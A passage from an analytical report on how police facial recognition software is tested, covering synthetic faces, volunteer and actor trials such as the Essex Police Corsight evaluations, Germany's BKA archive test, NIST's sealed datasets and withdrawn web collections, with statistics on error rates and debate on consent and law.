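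With a good synthetic set this did no harm on such photographs, because the software still recognised everybody. On more varied photographs, a threshold from a different synthetic set made the software reject 28% of pairs of photographs showing the same person. A police force that set its cameras this way would miss wanted people. Even the strictest false-match rate in Apila's experiment, one in 100,000, is about a thousand times looser than live facial recognition with a large watchlist requires.

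Synthetic faces do better at ranking products. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic collections and seven real ones. The best two synthetic collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the models in much the same order as the real collections did, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). They were much worse at predicting error rates under strict settings. When the threshold was high enough to exclude every false match, the share of genuine pairs a model missed differed from the figure for real faces by 24 percentage points on average.

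The choice of collection matters a great deal. SynMulti-PIE looked like "a good substitution" for real faces when *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2021) introduced it for this purpose. But in the comparison of 24 models, its average rank correlation was 0.03, so its ranking was hardly better than random.

### What still needs real faces

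Whitney and Norman (2024) warn that synthetic data carry a high risk of false confidence. A force can reduce that risk by using artificial faces for early work, such as finding which kinds of blur or camera angle cause problems, and then checking the results on real people. Apila recommends setting the final threshold on representative real data. eu-LISA is the EU agency that runs the central system for border checks, and according to Apila, its policy brief *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU* also treats operational data as essential for measuring accuracy.

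The check should use the same camera conditions and the same groups of people as the synthetic test. Geradts recommends using at least one real collection and a second generator. To check synthetic filler faces, a laboratory could search for the same volunteers twice, once among real filler faces and once among synthetic ones, and compare the highest scores. If the scores agreed for every group, later tests could leave out the real filler faces. A poor result on synthetic faces also needs checking before anyone rejects a product, because the generator may have made the faces too similar.

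The real face images can come from volunteers or stay with a laboratory that is not allowed to share them, so none of this testing requires scanning people on the street.

A purely synthetic test does well on the five questions. It captures no passers-by, and no officer acts on the output. It does involve the people in the generator's training photographs without their consent, and most of them will never know, but developers took those photographs from the web long before the test. The identifiable data are any real faces that have leaked into the set, usually without names, and any real photographs used for validation. The police can't use an invented face to find anybody. The test leaves behind a set of pictures that other testers can reuse, and Geradts plans to release his.

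That changes if a force trains its own generator on custody photographs to get faces more like those of the people it arrests. The evidence on memorisation suggests that this would produce better filler faces but also more copies of real suspects' faces. The force would hold nothing new, since it already has the originals. But anyone who received the set as harmless artificial data might get recognisable pictures of people the police once arrested.

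## Testing with volunteers and paid actors

Unlike artificial faces, volunteers are real people with known identities who have agreed to take part. Police in Berlin and Nice have used volunteers in street trials, and British forces have hired actors.

Two British teams tested live facial recognition software from Corsight at a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory measured a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89%, while researchers from the University of Cambridge measured 51%.

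### The Equitability Study Dataset

The laboratory used the Equitability Study Dataset, a set of footage and photographs that it had collected in 2022 for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how it collected them. Most of the recruits came from agencies that supply actors and extras. The Metropolitan Police also offered police cadets, members of its youth organisation, aged 12 to 18. The Corsight test used 401 recruits: 98 Asian, 111 Black, 168 white and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. Testers call such recruits the *cohort*.

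The dataset includes far more people who did not volunteer. The filler is about 180,000 custody photographs of about 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 pictures each of Asian, Black and white men and women. The *crowd* is everyone else in the video, which covers five live police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. Staff counted the people walking towards the cameras in one minute of every half hour, and estimated from this that about 132,000 had passed in 34.5 hours.

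On the day of each deployment, a photographer took a custody-style picture of every recruit. The recruits then mixed with the crowd and walked past the police cameras, normally ten times each, on a loop that took at least a minute. Staff scanned the barcode on each recruit's numbered badge for every walk to record who had passed and when. The laboratory asked the recruits to walk normally and not to look down at their phones, but they could wear hats and sunglasses.

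The police left the recruits off their watchlist because alerts for them would have interrupted the search for real suspects. The police saved the video, and the laboratory later ran it through the software twice. The first run used a watchlist of the recruits' photographs plus the filler, so any walk without a correct match was a miss. The second used the filler alone, so any match for a recruit was false. The laboratory recorded every score of 35 or more so that it could calculate the results for any higher threshold without another run.

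The laboratory first tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. It reused the data to test Corsight's software, in a report dated May 2025 and published in March 2026. Testers have also used the data to test Cognitec's database-search software. NEC's software recognised 89% of recruits at its default threshold, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.017% for a watchlist of 10,000. Corsight's had the same rates with a watchlist of 18,000, so it was slightly more accurate on this footage.

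Reusing the dataset repeats its flaws. All five days were bright and sunny. The cadets all came on the busiest day, when taller people often hid shorter ones from the cameras. NEC's software recognised 83% of recruits under 20 and 90% of older ones, and Mansfield attributes the difference to a mixture of age, height and crowding. Running another product on the same video cannot separate these causes.

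The photographs may also be too easy to match. Mansfield searched for the recruits using about 4,000 still pictures, including selfies, and NEC's software put the right person first every time. But each recruit's reference picture and search pictures came from the same project, and usually the same day. An investigator may have only a blurred still and a custody photograph from years earlier.

### Results by group

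The laboratory's results for Corsight's software differ much more between groups for false matches than for correct ones. The false positive rates here are for the full watchlist of 180,000:

| Group | People | TPIR at 55 | FPIR at 40 | FPIR at 50 | FPIR at 55 | FPIR at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 89.2% | 4.34% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian men | 45 | 92.4% | 2.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% | 0 |
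| Black women | 60 | 87.8% | 10.24% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| Black men | 51 | 94.3% | 3.14% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0 |
| White women | 82 | 88.8% | 0.24% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White men | 86 | 86.5% | 0.35% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No recruit triggered a false alert above a threshold of 61. The differences in FPIR were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55. The differences in TPIR were not significant either.

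The laboratory calls software equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups has negligible consequences for the people affected. By this criterion, Corsight's software was equitable at thresholds 55 and 63. At 50, the result depended on the size of the watchlist. With 18,000 faces, the expected false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women was 0.267%, which exceeds the national guideline of 0.1%. With 1,800 faces, it was 0.027%, so the laboratory judged the software equitable.

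"Equitable" therefore does not mean equal error rates. The rates at threshold 50 imply that 19 of the 21 false alerts involved Black recruits, although Black people made up just over a quarter of the cohort. A smaller watchlist makes false alerts rarer for everyone but does not change each group's share of them.

### What 60 people can show

At threshold 55, the measured FPIR was 0.54% for Black recruits and zero for white recruits. The laboratory gives a p-value of 0.24 for the comparison between ethnic groups, so if the software treated all groups alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time. This does not show that the software treats them alike, and the laboratory says there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference.

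The equitability criterion counts only statistically significant differences. A smaller test finds fewer of them, so a force could improve its software's chances of passing by recruiting fewer people. The laboratory's results at lower thresholds are better evidence that the software makes more false matches for Black women, because those thresholds produce enough errors to compare.

How low could the test show the rate for Black women to be? Take threshold 63, where nobody triggered a false alert. The Rule of 3, applied to women rather than walks, gives these upper limits:

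- With 60 women and a watchlist of 180,000: 3 ÷ 60 = 5%.
- With a watchlist of 18,000, if false matches fall in proportion: 5% ÷ 10 = 0.5%.

The guideline is 0.1%, so testing 60 women with no false alerts cannot show that the software meets it for Black women. That would take about 300 women with no false alerts against the full watchlist.

But the women made about 600 walks in total. If each walk were an independent trial, the limit for a watchlist of 18,000 would be 0.05%, and the software would pass comfortably. The result depends on whether ten walks by one woman count as ten trials or closer to one.

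A volunteer's ten walks are not independent trials, because she has the same face each time. If she resembles someone in the filler, she may trigger false alerts repeatedly. The rates in the table imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts at threshold 55, in half of her ten walks. A Black man and an Asian man caused one each. Repeated walks show how light and pose affect one person's score, but they are little help in estimating how many other people have a lookalike in the database.

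The laboratory deals with this by calculating a rate for each person and then averaging the rates, which gave the standard error of 0.13 percentage points at threshold 55. Treating all 3,988 walks as independent would have given about 0.07 points, so the walks provided only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Testing a second product on the same footage doesn't help either, because the footage shows the same 60 women.

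The limits are less severe for a smaller watchlist. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software at threshold 55, has about 2,000 people on a typical watchlist. One of the 60 women triggered false alerts at that threshold, which raises the upper limit from 5% to about 8% for 180,000 faces. For 2,000 faces, the upper limit would be about 0.09%, just inside the guideline, again assuming that false matches fall in proportion to watchlist size.

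### Consented image sets

Testers can include more people by using photographs that others have already collected with consent. Sony AI's FHIBE, a dataset released in 2025 for checking whether image software is fair, has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants and lets them withdraw.

FHIBE has about five times as many people as the Equitability Study cohort. If a laboratory searched for all of them in the filler and found no false matches, the upper limit on FPIR would be about 0.15% for 180,000 faces and 0.015% for 18,000. The limit for each ethnic group would still be higher, because each group has fewer people.

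These are photographs, not video of people walking past a police camera, so they cannot replace a street test of TPIR. They also could not replace the filler, which has 58 times as many people. If participants withdraw, later tests can no longer repeat earlier ones exactly. A force would also need to establish that both the licence and the participants' consent cover police software, because someone who is happy to help make cameras fairer may not want to help the police identify people.

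### The Chelmsford field test

The Cambridge researchers tested Corsight's software in Chelmsford in February 2025 by having 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans while the police were using them. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey report the results in *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026), a study commissioned by Essex Police. At threshold 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Incorrect identifications were extremely rare.

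Chance does not explain the gap of 38 percentage points between this result and the laboratory's. Even if each actor is counted only once, random variation would rarely move the Cambridge figure by more than about seven points. The threshold does not explain the gap either, because it was the same in both tests.

The conditions probably explain some of the difference. The laboratory tested on five sunny summer days, whereas Chelmsford in February would have had weaker light and more people in hats and scarves. The laboratory also matched its recruits against good photographs taken the same day. If the Chelmsford watchlist used older or poorer pictures, the system would have missed more people.

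The cameras and software may also have differed. Live software has to respond within seconds, and Mansfield notes that it may limit the number of faces or video frames it processes in a busy scene. Essex Police used its own vans and settings, and Corsight later changed both the algorithm and the camera configuration. On the other hand, Mansfield warns that in tests that replayed footage, compressing the saved video may have reduced accuracy.

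The most likely explanation is a combination of winter conditions and how Essex had set up its cameras. TPIR varied only from 84% to 93% across the laboratory's five days, so ordinary changes of place and date would not explain the difference. If the researchers kept the Chelmsford video, the laboratory could run it through the software version it tested. A TPIR still near 50% would suggest that the cameras and conditions were the cause, while a much higher TPIR would suggest live processing or the software version. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public bodies in Essex, suggested that the force bring the two teams together to explain their different results.

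The Cambridge figure is more relevant to a force deciding whether live facial recognition is worth using, because it measures the force's own system. If ten wanted people walk past, the police should expect about five correct alerts instead of nine. Essex Police's summary of the two studies, *Live Facial Recognition*, describes both as showing that the algorithm "performs at a high level", which is generous given that the system missed half the people it was meant to find in the Cambridge study.

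### The disagreement over bias

The Cambridge test also found a larger difference between ethnic groups. If 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the camera, the system would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people, according to *Equality impact assessment*, the force's own review (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026). The system also recognised men more often than women.

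Essex Police contrasts this statistically significant result with the laboratory's finding of no significant difference. But both tests found that the software recognised Black people more often. The gap in the laboratory's data was about three percentage points between Black and white recruits (95% confidence interval roughly −1 to 7) and about eight points between Black and white men. The eight-point gap exaggerates the difference because it compares the highest and lowest of six groups, and more Black recruits attended on the day with the best results. Still, the laboratory's figures are weak grounds for dismissing the Cambridge researchers' finding.

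If the system recognises one group more often, the police enforce the law unequally even when the matches are correct, because a white suspect has a better chance of walking past unnoticed. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that this difference "warrants further investigation". In searches for missing people, the difference disadvantages white people, since the system is more likely to overlook a white child.

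There is less evidence on false matches. Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations in the Cambridge test but four of the six false identifications, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the six were independent, four or more would involve Black people by chance about 3% of the time. They may not have been independent, since one woman caused most of the false alerts in the laboratory test. The Cambridge report calls the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right. Ashby and colleagues nevertheless list the study as showing no disparity in incorrect identifications.

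Essex Police also examined its previous deployments and found no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. The review cannot settle the question, because records of alerts leave out the people the cameras missed. The force does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so it cannot tell whether the ethnic makeup of the alerts reflects that of the lists.

### Deployment before testing

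Essex Police had been using the system since August 2024, six months before the Cambridge test. By then it had limited evidence from a two-day acceptance test in July 2024, which involved police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities and produced no false positives at a threshold of 45. It chose a threshold of 55 for live use.

The force also relied on results that Corsight supplied from American tests, including false match rates of about one in 1,000 for four groups. That rate would be useless on the street, because with 2,000 people on the watchlist, about 86% of innocent passers-by would trigger an alert. At threshold 55, Corsight's software has a false match rate of around one in 100 million, so small differences between groups at one in 1,000 are little evidence of how it performs at that threshold. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and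 accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the figures Corsight cited.

An earlier version of the equality assessment made a different error. Biometric Update reports that the assessment promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, a figure that came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Scores from NEC's and Corsight's software are not comparable, and the two products performed worst on different groups. In NEC's test, Black women had the lowest TPIR and Asian women the highest, while in Corsight's, white men had the lowest and Black men the highest.

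Before the pause, Essex Police had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, with 350 correct alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests, according to Ashby and colleagues. At the laboratory's overall FPIR, that many people and watchlists of 2,000 would produce about 50 false alerts. The difference may be partly because Black people had most of the laboratory's false matches, and the laboratory deliberately included many more of them in its cohort and watchlist than Essex would normally encounter. Cameras that miss half the wanted people may also produce fewer false alerts, and the count of faces may include the same person more than once.

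Three of the four false alerts came between 18 and 26 August 2025. One involved a very small picture that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, just above the threshold, and the two people looked alike. The third involved a side-on picture of a missing child and scored 75.46, far above any false match among the laboratory's recruits. The laboratory's filler images were custody photographs, which are normally frontal, so its test could not show how the software handles family pictures of missing people.

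Essex Police attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images. But Ashby and colleagues describe the picture in the 55.19 match as of reasonable quality, and say the child's picture was well above the recommended file size. File size is a poor guide to whether a face is usable, since a large, sharp picture can still show only one side of the face.

The force stopped deployments on 26 August. Ashby and colleagues attribute the pause to the false alerts but also list it among the responses to the Cambridge study. In its public statements, the force mentions only the study. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit. Big Brother Watch objected that the force had scanned 2.5 million people with a system it "had not even tested". That overlooks the acceptance test, but the system had been in use for months before anyone outside the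 company measured how many wanted people the cameras missed in Essex.

During the pause, Corsight said it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications. The force raised the minimum face size, both in watchlist pictures and on camera. It kept the threshold at 55, although the Cambridge researchers had suggested lowering it. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, had advised that lowering it to 51 might not be worth it, because this would add 1.7 percentage points to correct identifications but also 0.23 points to false alarms.

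That comparison is less convincing for Essex. The 0.23-point increase in FPIR must refer to the watchlist of 180,000, because FPIR with 18,000 faces was only 0.052% even at threshold 50. With 2,000 faces, the increase would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 people. The 1.7-point gain also comes from the laboratory's footage, where the software already recognised nearly everyone. A lower threshold might find many more wanted people on cameras that miss half of them.

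Deployments resumed in April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, Corsight reported 22 deployments, 353,000 faces scanned, 173 alerts and 57 arrests, with no false matches. These figures suggest that false alerts remain rare, but they don't measure whether the system now misses fewer people or performs more evenly across ethnic groups, which another test with actors could measure. Finding more wanted people would not necessarily reduce crime, and Big Brother Watch points out that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments.

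### What the volunteers agreed to

The recruits in the Equitability Study consented to the use of their pictures and personal details in further tests of facial recognition for policing. The Metropolitan Police keeps a table linking their names to their badge numbers, so it can find someone's data if they exercise their rights over it. This is a reasonable arrangement for adults who took a paid job.

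Even the recruits may not have expected the test to reveal whether they had been in police custody. Mansfield describes a check for recruits who also appeared in the filler custody photographs, since a correct match with a recruit's own photograph would otherwise count as a false positive. The laboratory investigated six suspiciously high scores and removed four people from the filler. The matches had apparently revealed to the testers that four recruits had been in custody.

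The cadets' consent is harder to rely on. A 12-year-old may find it difficult to refuse the police force that runs their youth group, and can hardly foresee years of reuse by different companies' software. Children are still worth including, because the police put missing children and some young suspects on watchlists, and results for adults may not apply to them. It would be fairer to recruit children through someone other than the police, require a parent's consent as well as the child's, and ask again when the child turns 18.

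On the first of the five questions, the people captured without consent far outnumber the volunteers. About 132,000 passers-by appear in the video and 116,000 people in the filler. The police were already scanning the passers-by for their own operation, so the test did not cause that intrusion, but it did give them a reason to keep the video.

The identifiable data are the recruits' photographs, the custody photographs and the crowd's faces. The laboratory holds no names for the crowd, but its method comes close to identifying them because each replay compares everyone in the video with the custody photographs. When a comparison scores 35 or more, the log stores the face from the video, the most similar custody photograph and that photograph's file name. This threshold is so low that the log probably included thousands of passers-by, most of them matched wrongly but some correctly. The laboratory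 removes the crowd's results before its analysis, and no officer acts on them.

Police could use such data, if they had it, to check their software's settings. After its first false alert, in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police checked its settings by replaying the day's footage at the police station against the same watchlist, with the threshold lowered to 40. The software flagged four more people, who looked like people on the list. The replay searched a crowd of 39,401 faces a second time.

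The Equitability Study left a dataset that Mansfield describes as available to British law enforcement for future tests. Essex Police normally deletes footage of its deployments within 31 days, but the 2022 test footage was still in use three years later. A police force that holds the footage can search it to find out who was on Oxford Street on three days in July 2022. Keeping the footage only at the laboratory, and barring its release for investigations, would prevent such searches.

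A test on a closed street, with hired extras as the crowd, would avoid filming passers-by but cost more. In existing footage, the laboratory could blur every face except the recruits', whom it can find by their badges and logged times. The laboratory keeps the crowd in its tests because live software has to cope with many faces at once. Artificial faces could replace those of the passers-by, provided that the laboratory first checked that the change did not alter the recruits' scores.

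## Testing on photographs of people who were not asked

Nobody has recruited enough volunteers to fill a database the size of a national police archive. The archive is a convenient substitute because the police already hold the photographs, know who is in them and often have several of the same person. This is why the British laboratory could use custody photographs as filler. But the people in these photographs never agreed to take part in a test, and few could have refused to be photographed.

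### The German federal police test

In 2019 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), tested face search software on a copy of most of the national police archive. It hired Fraunhofer IGD, a computer graphics research institute, to compare four commercial products, and gave it about five million frontal photographs of about three million people from the INPOL-Z database. Police take these photographs of people they are investigating, so the archive can include people who have not been convicted.

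Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluierung der Erkennungsgenauigkeit am Markt erhältlicher Gesichtsidentifizierungssysteme* (2019) identifies the products only as A, B, C and D. Each searched about 4.8 million photographs, all but 404 of them from the police archive. The institute held back other pictures as probes:

- 10,000 random people who had another photograph in the database, and 10,000 who had none
- 10,000 people with glasses and 10,000 whom the police had recorded as bearded
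- 20,000 half-profile pictures, with the head turned 45 degrees, half of them of people in the database
- 160,000 deliberately spoiled copies of the first set, for example compressed, shrunk, blurred or overprinted with text
- several thousand pictures of volunteers, some taken over nine years and others from up to 21 angles

The size of the main sets comes from the Rule of 30. In NIST's 2018 test, the best software missed about 0.3% of people, and at that rate it takes 10,000 searches to see 30 misses.

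German investigators normally run such software without a threshold. It returns the 100 most similar faces, and a trained examiner looks through them. A search succeeds *at rank 100* if the right person appears anywhere on that list, and at rank 1 only if they are at the top. The table gives the share of searches that missed:

| System | Random people, rank 1 | Random people, rank 100 | Beards, rank 100 | Half-profile, rank 100 |
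|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92% | 0.29% | 0.62% | 3.0% |
| B | 0.85% | 0.31% | 0.42% | 23.0% |
| C | 6.56% | 3.16% | 3.53% | 3.7% |
| D | 1.20% | 1.15% | 1.76% | 40.2% |

The two best systems therefore missed about 30 of 10,000 people at rank 100. Glasses made no significant difference at that rank. Merging the lists from systems A and D cut the miss rate to 0.12%, less than half that of the better system alone.

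Rank 100 is a generous measure because even a successful search shows the examiner dozens of strangers. The test did not cover whether examiners choose correctly.

The measure also affects which product looks best. System D came third at rank 100. But if a force needed a threshold that kept false positives to 0.1% of searches, as it might for video surveillance, D would miss the fewest people at rank 1. A force that bought A for its investigators based on this test would have poor grounds for connecting it to street cameras.

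An investigator should also expect more misses than 0.3%, because both pictures in each pair came from police photo sessions. The spoiled copies partly imitate a bad still, but each began as a posed photograph. The BKA did not tell the institute people's sex or when the police had taken the pictures, so the test could not compare error rates for men and women, even though it covered three million people. It did not compare ethnic groups either.

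### Whether the test needed 4.8 million photographs

Needing 10,000 searches to measure the miss rate precisely does not justify storing millions of faces. The number of stored faces determines how hard each search is, since every extra face could outrank the right one, not how precise the measurement is.

Suppose that, for a given probe, a random stranger has probability p of scoring higher than the right person's photograph. Among N strangers, about N × p will outrank it. The right person makes a list of length k if fewer than k strangers do, so a search succeeds, roughly, when:

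p < k ÷ N

k ÷ N is 1 in 48,000 for both the top 100 of 4.8 million faces and the top 10 of 480,000. A random tenth of the database, scored at rank 10, should therefore give about the same miss rate as the whole database scored at rank 100. Chance would turn some borderline hits into misses and some borderline misses into hits, but over 10,000 searches those errors should largely cancel. By testing on a random tenth, the BKA could have left out roughly 2.6 million people.

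The smaller test would not be a complete replacement, partly because its rank-100 figure would be misleading. A person ranked 501st in the full database would rank about 51st in a random tenth of it. That counts as a success at rank 100, even though an examiner working with the full database would never see that person.

Software can also behave differently as a database grows. System D builds an index of the whole database to speed up searching, and whenever it found the right person, it put them in the top five. An index of a tenth of the faces might not work the same way. Testers who use a small database to estimate the false positive rate for a larger one also have to assume that the rate rises in proportion to the database's size, which is not true of every product.

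Testers can check these assumptions by starting with a small database and repeating the test as they add faces. NIST's 2018 test used databases of 640,000 to 12 million people, and misses rose only slowly with size. Fraunhofer IGD kept the same database throughout, so its results do not show how many faces the BKA needed. If the miss rate had followed a steady trend at 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 faces, testing on the remaining millions would have added little, whereas an irregular trend would have given the BKA a much better reason to use them.

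One of the most useful findings required only the volunteers' photographs. Systems B and D failed on many half-profile pictures because, at the makers' default settings, they could not extract a template from them. Template extraction happens before the search begins, so the size of the database does not affect it. In pictures of 181 volunteers with their heads turned 45 degrees, B missed 28% and D missed 63%, while A and C missed 1% or less. Testers would have known from these results which settings to question, without using the police archive.

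The volunteers' pictures were too few to separate the good products from each other, though. With 257 pictures and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which covers both A's 0.3% and D's 1.2%. The archive was useful for this finer comparison and for showing what a real database contains. The institute removed 1,621 supposed portraits that showed things like tattoos or people's backs, and none of the products could process another 324 pictures, some of which showed the soles of shoes.

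### The dispute over the law

The public learned of the test because Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, obtained the report through a freedom of information request. The BKA called the project scientific research. German law lets the BKA reuse people's personal data for specific research if anonymous data will not do and the public interest clearly outweighs their interests.

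Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner at the time, doubted that comparing products counted as science. According to heise online's *Facial recognition*, he wrote in June 2022 that the test lacked a legal basis but raised no formal objection because lawyers disagreed about the rules. His office repeated the criticism to Marx in July 2023 (BfDI, 2023). It explained that facial images used to identify people are specially protected data, so the police need either a statute or the person's consent to process them.

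The BKA then changed its argument. According to heise online's *BKA on software tests with millions of police photos*, it relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which permits processing that a legal duty or a substantial public interest requires. The police must keep their data processing accurate and secure, and the BKA considers testing part of that duty. Mark Zöller, a law professor in Munich, objected that security authorities cannot rely on general data protection law and must follow the statute written for them.

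A police force that never checked its software would fail in its duty of accuracy, but that duty does not settle which data the force may use, or how much. Testing on a tenth of the archive might have satisfied it. The commissioner's office later softened its view, accepting that the police may test on the basis of the regulation and that citing the wrong legal basis does not necessarily make the processing unlawful. It still called the legal position unsatisfactory and asked for a specific law.

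In September 2025 Janik Besendorf, an IT security expert, sued the BKA at the administrative court in Wiesbaden with the Chaos Computer Club's support. The police had photographed him in 2018 over an allegation of trespassing. heise online's *Biometric tests with police data* reports that he cannot ask the BKA to delete his pictures until the case is over, because deletion could destroy evidence. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

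Besendorf also suspects that the BKA passed his picture to others. The BKA denies this. It says that staff used an encrypted disk to transfer the photographs to a computer in a locked room, then switched off the USB ports. It says the computer was never connected to the internet or to other police systems, and that it later deleted the data permanently. Fraunhofer's experts entered the room under supervision but, according to the BKA, could not view the photographs. Somebody on the project must have looked at some of them, since the report describes what the rejected ones show, but that could have been BKA staff.

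These precautions address most of the risk of a leak. The BKA also replaced names with code numbers, but this helps less because a face identifies a person even without a name.

### A bill to authorise testing and training

The commissioner may get the specific law, though in a much broader form than the 2019 test would have needed. A bill of May 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), would let the BKA use personal data it already holds to develop, check, alter or train IT products, including self-learning ones. The data would have to be necessary for the BKA's work, "in particular" because only unaltered data will do or because removing identities would take disproportionate effort. Because "in particular" introduces examples, the only firm condition is that the BKA needs the data for its work.

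The bill bans training on data from bugged homes and hacked devices, but the ban does not mention testing. The bill also requires the BKA to prevent discriminatory algorithms, without specifying how. It orders the BKA to delete unneeded data immediately after searching the internet for a suspect's face, which is a separate new power, but the testing clause contains no such instruction. The government plans neither an expiry date nor an evaluation.

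The bill would also let the BKA send the data to other bodies, including private companies and recipients abroad, as long as the people who receive it are under a duty of secrecy and use it only for the permitted purpose. The BKA defended its 2019 test by insisting that the photographs had never left its control, a defence it would not need under the bill.

Training deserves stricter rules than testing, but the bill puts both under the same clause. Training on photographs changes the software, and those changes remain after the company deletes the photographs. After a test, the tester can delete the photographs and keep only the error rates.

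The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil liberties organisation, criticised the draft in April for placing weak conditions on the use of large amounts of police data, some of it highly sensitive. The Bundestag, the parliament, first debated the package on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that almost everyone except the police representatives wanted changes at an expert hearing in September, but that the discussion centred on internet face searches and data analysis. The package was still only planned in late 2026, according to *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!*, a donation appeal by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. The organisation wants to challenge the package in the constitutional court, and warns that the police could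 train AI on the data of witnesses and victims as well as suspects.

### NIST's sealed collections

NIST also relies on photographs that other agencies took for other reasons. Its 2019 comparison of demographic groups used about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The photographs came from the FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and included mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration benefit applications and border crossings.

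NIST does not release these collections. A company submits a compiled program, NIST runs it on its own computers, and the company receives the results without seeing the faces. NIST also limits how often each company may submit, because a company that could try hundreds of versions would gradually fit its software to the test. Keeping the pictures secret protects privacy, and pictures that companies have already obtained are no longer a fair test of their products. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test or checking whether NIST has labelled the pictures correctly.

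In a 2019 article for *Slate*, *The Government Is Using the Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*, Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont objected that the programme used pictures of sexually exploited children, visa applicants and dead people whom the police had once arrested. NIST answered that other agencies had collected the data for their own purposes, that it followed the rules on research with human subjects, and that the pictures of children had never left the Department of Homeland Security. But NIST had published mugshots of about 500 of the dead people for researchers to download.

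Sealing a photograph protects the person in it from exposure but gives them no say in the test. A visa applicant who objects can opt out only by giving up the visa, and someone under arrest has no choice at all. Meanwhile, companies learn at public expense how to improve products that governments may use on the same people.

A test limited to volunteers would leave out many of the people who have most to fear from a false match, and it would be too small to measure rare errors for each group. NIST's demographic comparison found large differences that a few hundred volunteers might not have revealed. Agencies could at least tell people about the testing when photographing them and let them opt out. Losing a few thousand faces out of 18 million would hardly matter, although NIST would need to watch for groups that opted out in large numbers.

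### Collections from the web and the street

Academic collections have often had weaker protection. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million web photographs of nearly 100,000 people, for training and testing face recognition. Despite its name, the collection included journalists, academics and activists, some of them critics of surveillance. Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina recorded DukeMTMC with eight cameras they set up on campus in 2014. It follows more than 2,000 people, many of them students, from one camera to the next, and researchers used it to test software that tracks people by their general appearance.

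Both collections were public, so anyone could use them, including companies that sell surveillance equipment. After the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* drew attention to them in 2019, Microsoft and the Duke researchers took them down.

By then other people had copies. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that both collections were still available through file-sharing sites or in modified versions, and that researchers had used them in hundreds of papers after the withdrawal. The modified versions can be hard to recognise. ArcFace is the open-source recogniser in the experiment on low-quality police images, and its developers trained the published model on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M. A tester who uses only invented faces can therefore still depend on software trained on a withdrawn collection of real people's photographs.

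Köver notes that the EU's AI Act now bans the indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ban may prevent new collections of this kind, but it does not retrieve copies of the old ones.

### Reusing an archive and creating one

The five questions separate these cases quite clearly:

| | BKA test | NIST's sealed tests | MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|---|
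| Captured without consent | About 3 million people in a police archive | Arrested people, visa applicants, travellers | People with photographs on the web, people on a campus |
| Identifiable data | Second copies of the photographs, and new templates | Second copies of the photographs | Faces labelled with names, video of people's routes |
| Usable for policing | The police already held and searched the originals | Government agencies already held the originals | Yes, by anyone with a copy |
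| Officers act on the output | No | No | No |
| What remains | Error rates, if the BKA deleted the rest | A collection for future tests | Copies beyond anyone's control |

The BKA's test used a great many people's photographs but gave the police no new way to find them, because the BKA had been running face searches on the archive since 2008. The two research collections, by contrast, turned scattered pictures and footage of pedestrians into new material that a stranger could search or use to train tracking software. DukeMTMC was therefore worse than the German test in terms of surveillance infrastructure, even though it involved far fewer people.

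Reusing existing photographs can still create new surveillance, and the German test came close to doing so in two places. The BKA's existing software searched only frontal photographs, but the BKA also supplied about three million half-profile pictures. The institute used some of these as probes and never added them to the database. If it had added them and the BKA had kept the templates, officers could have searched those pictures by face for the first time.

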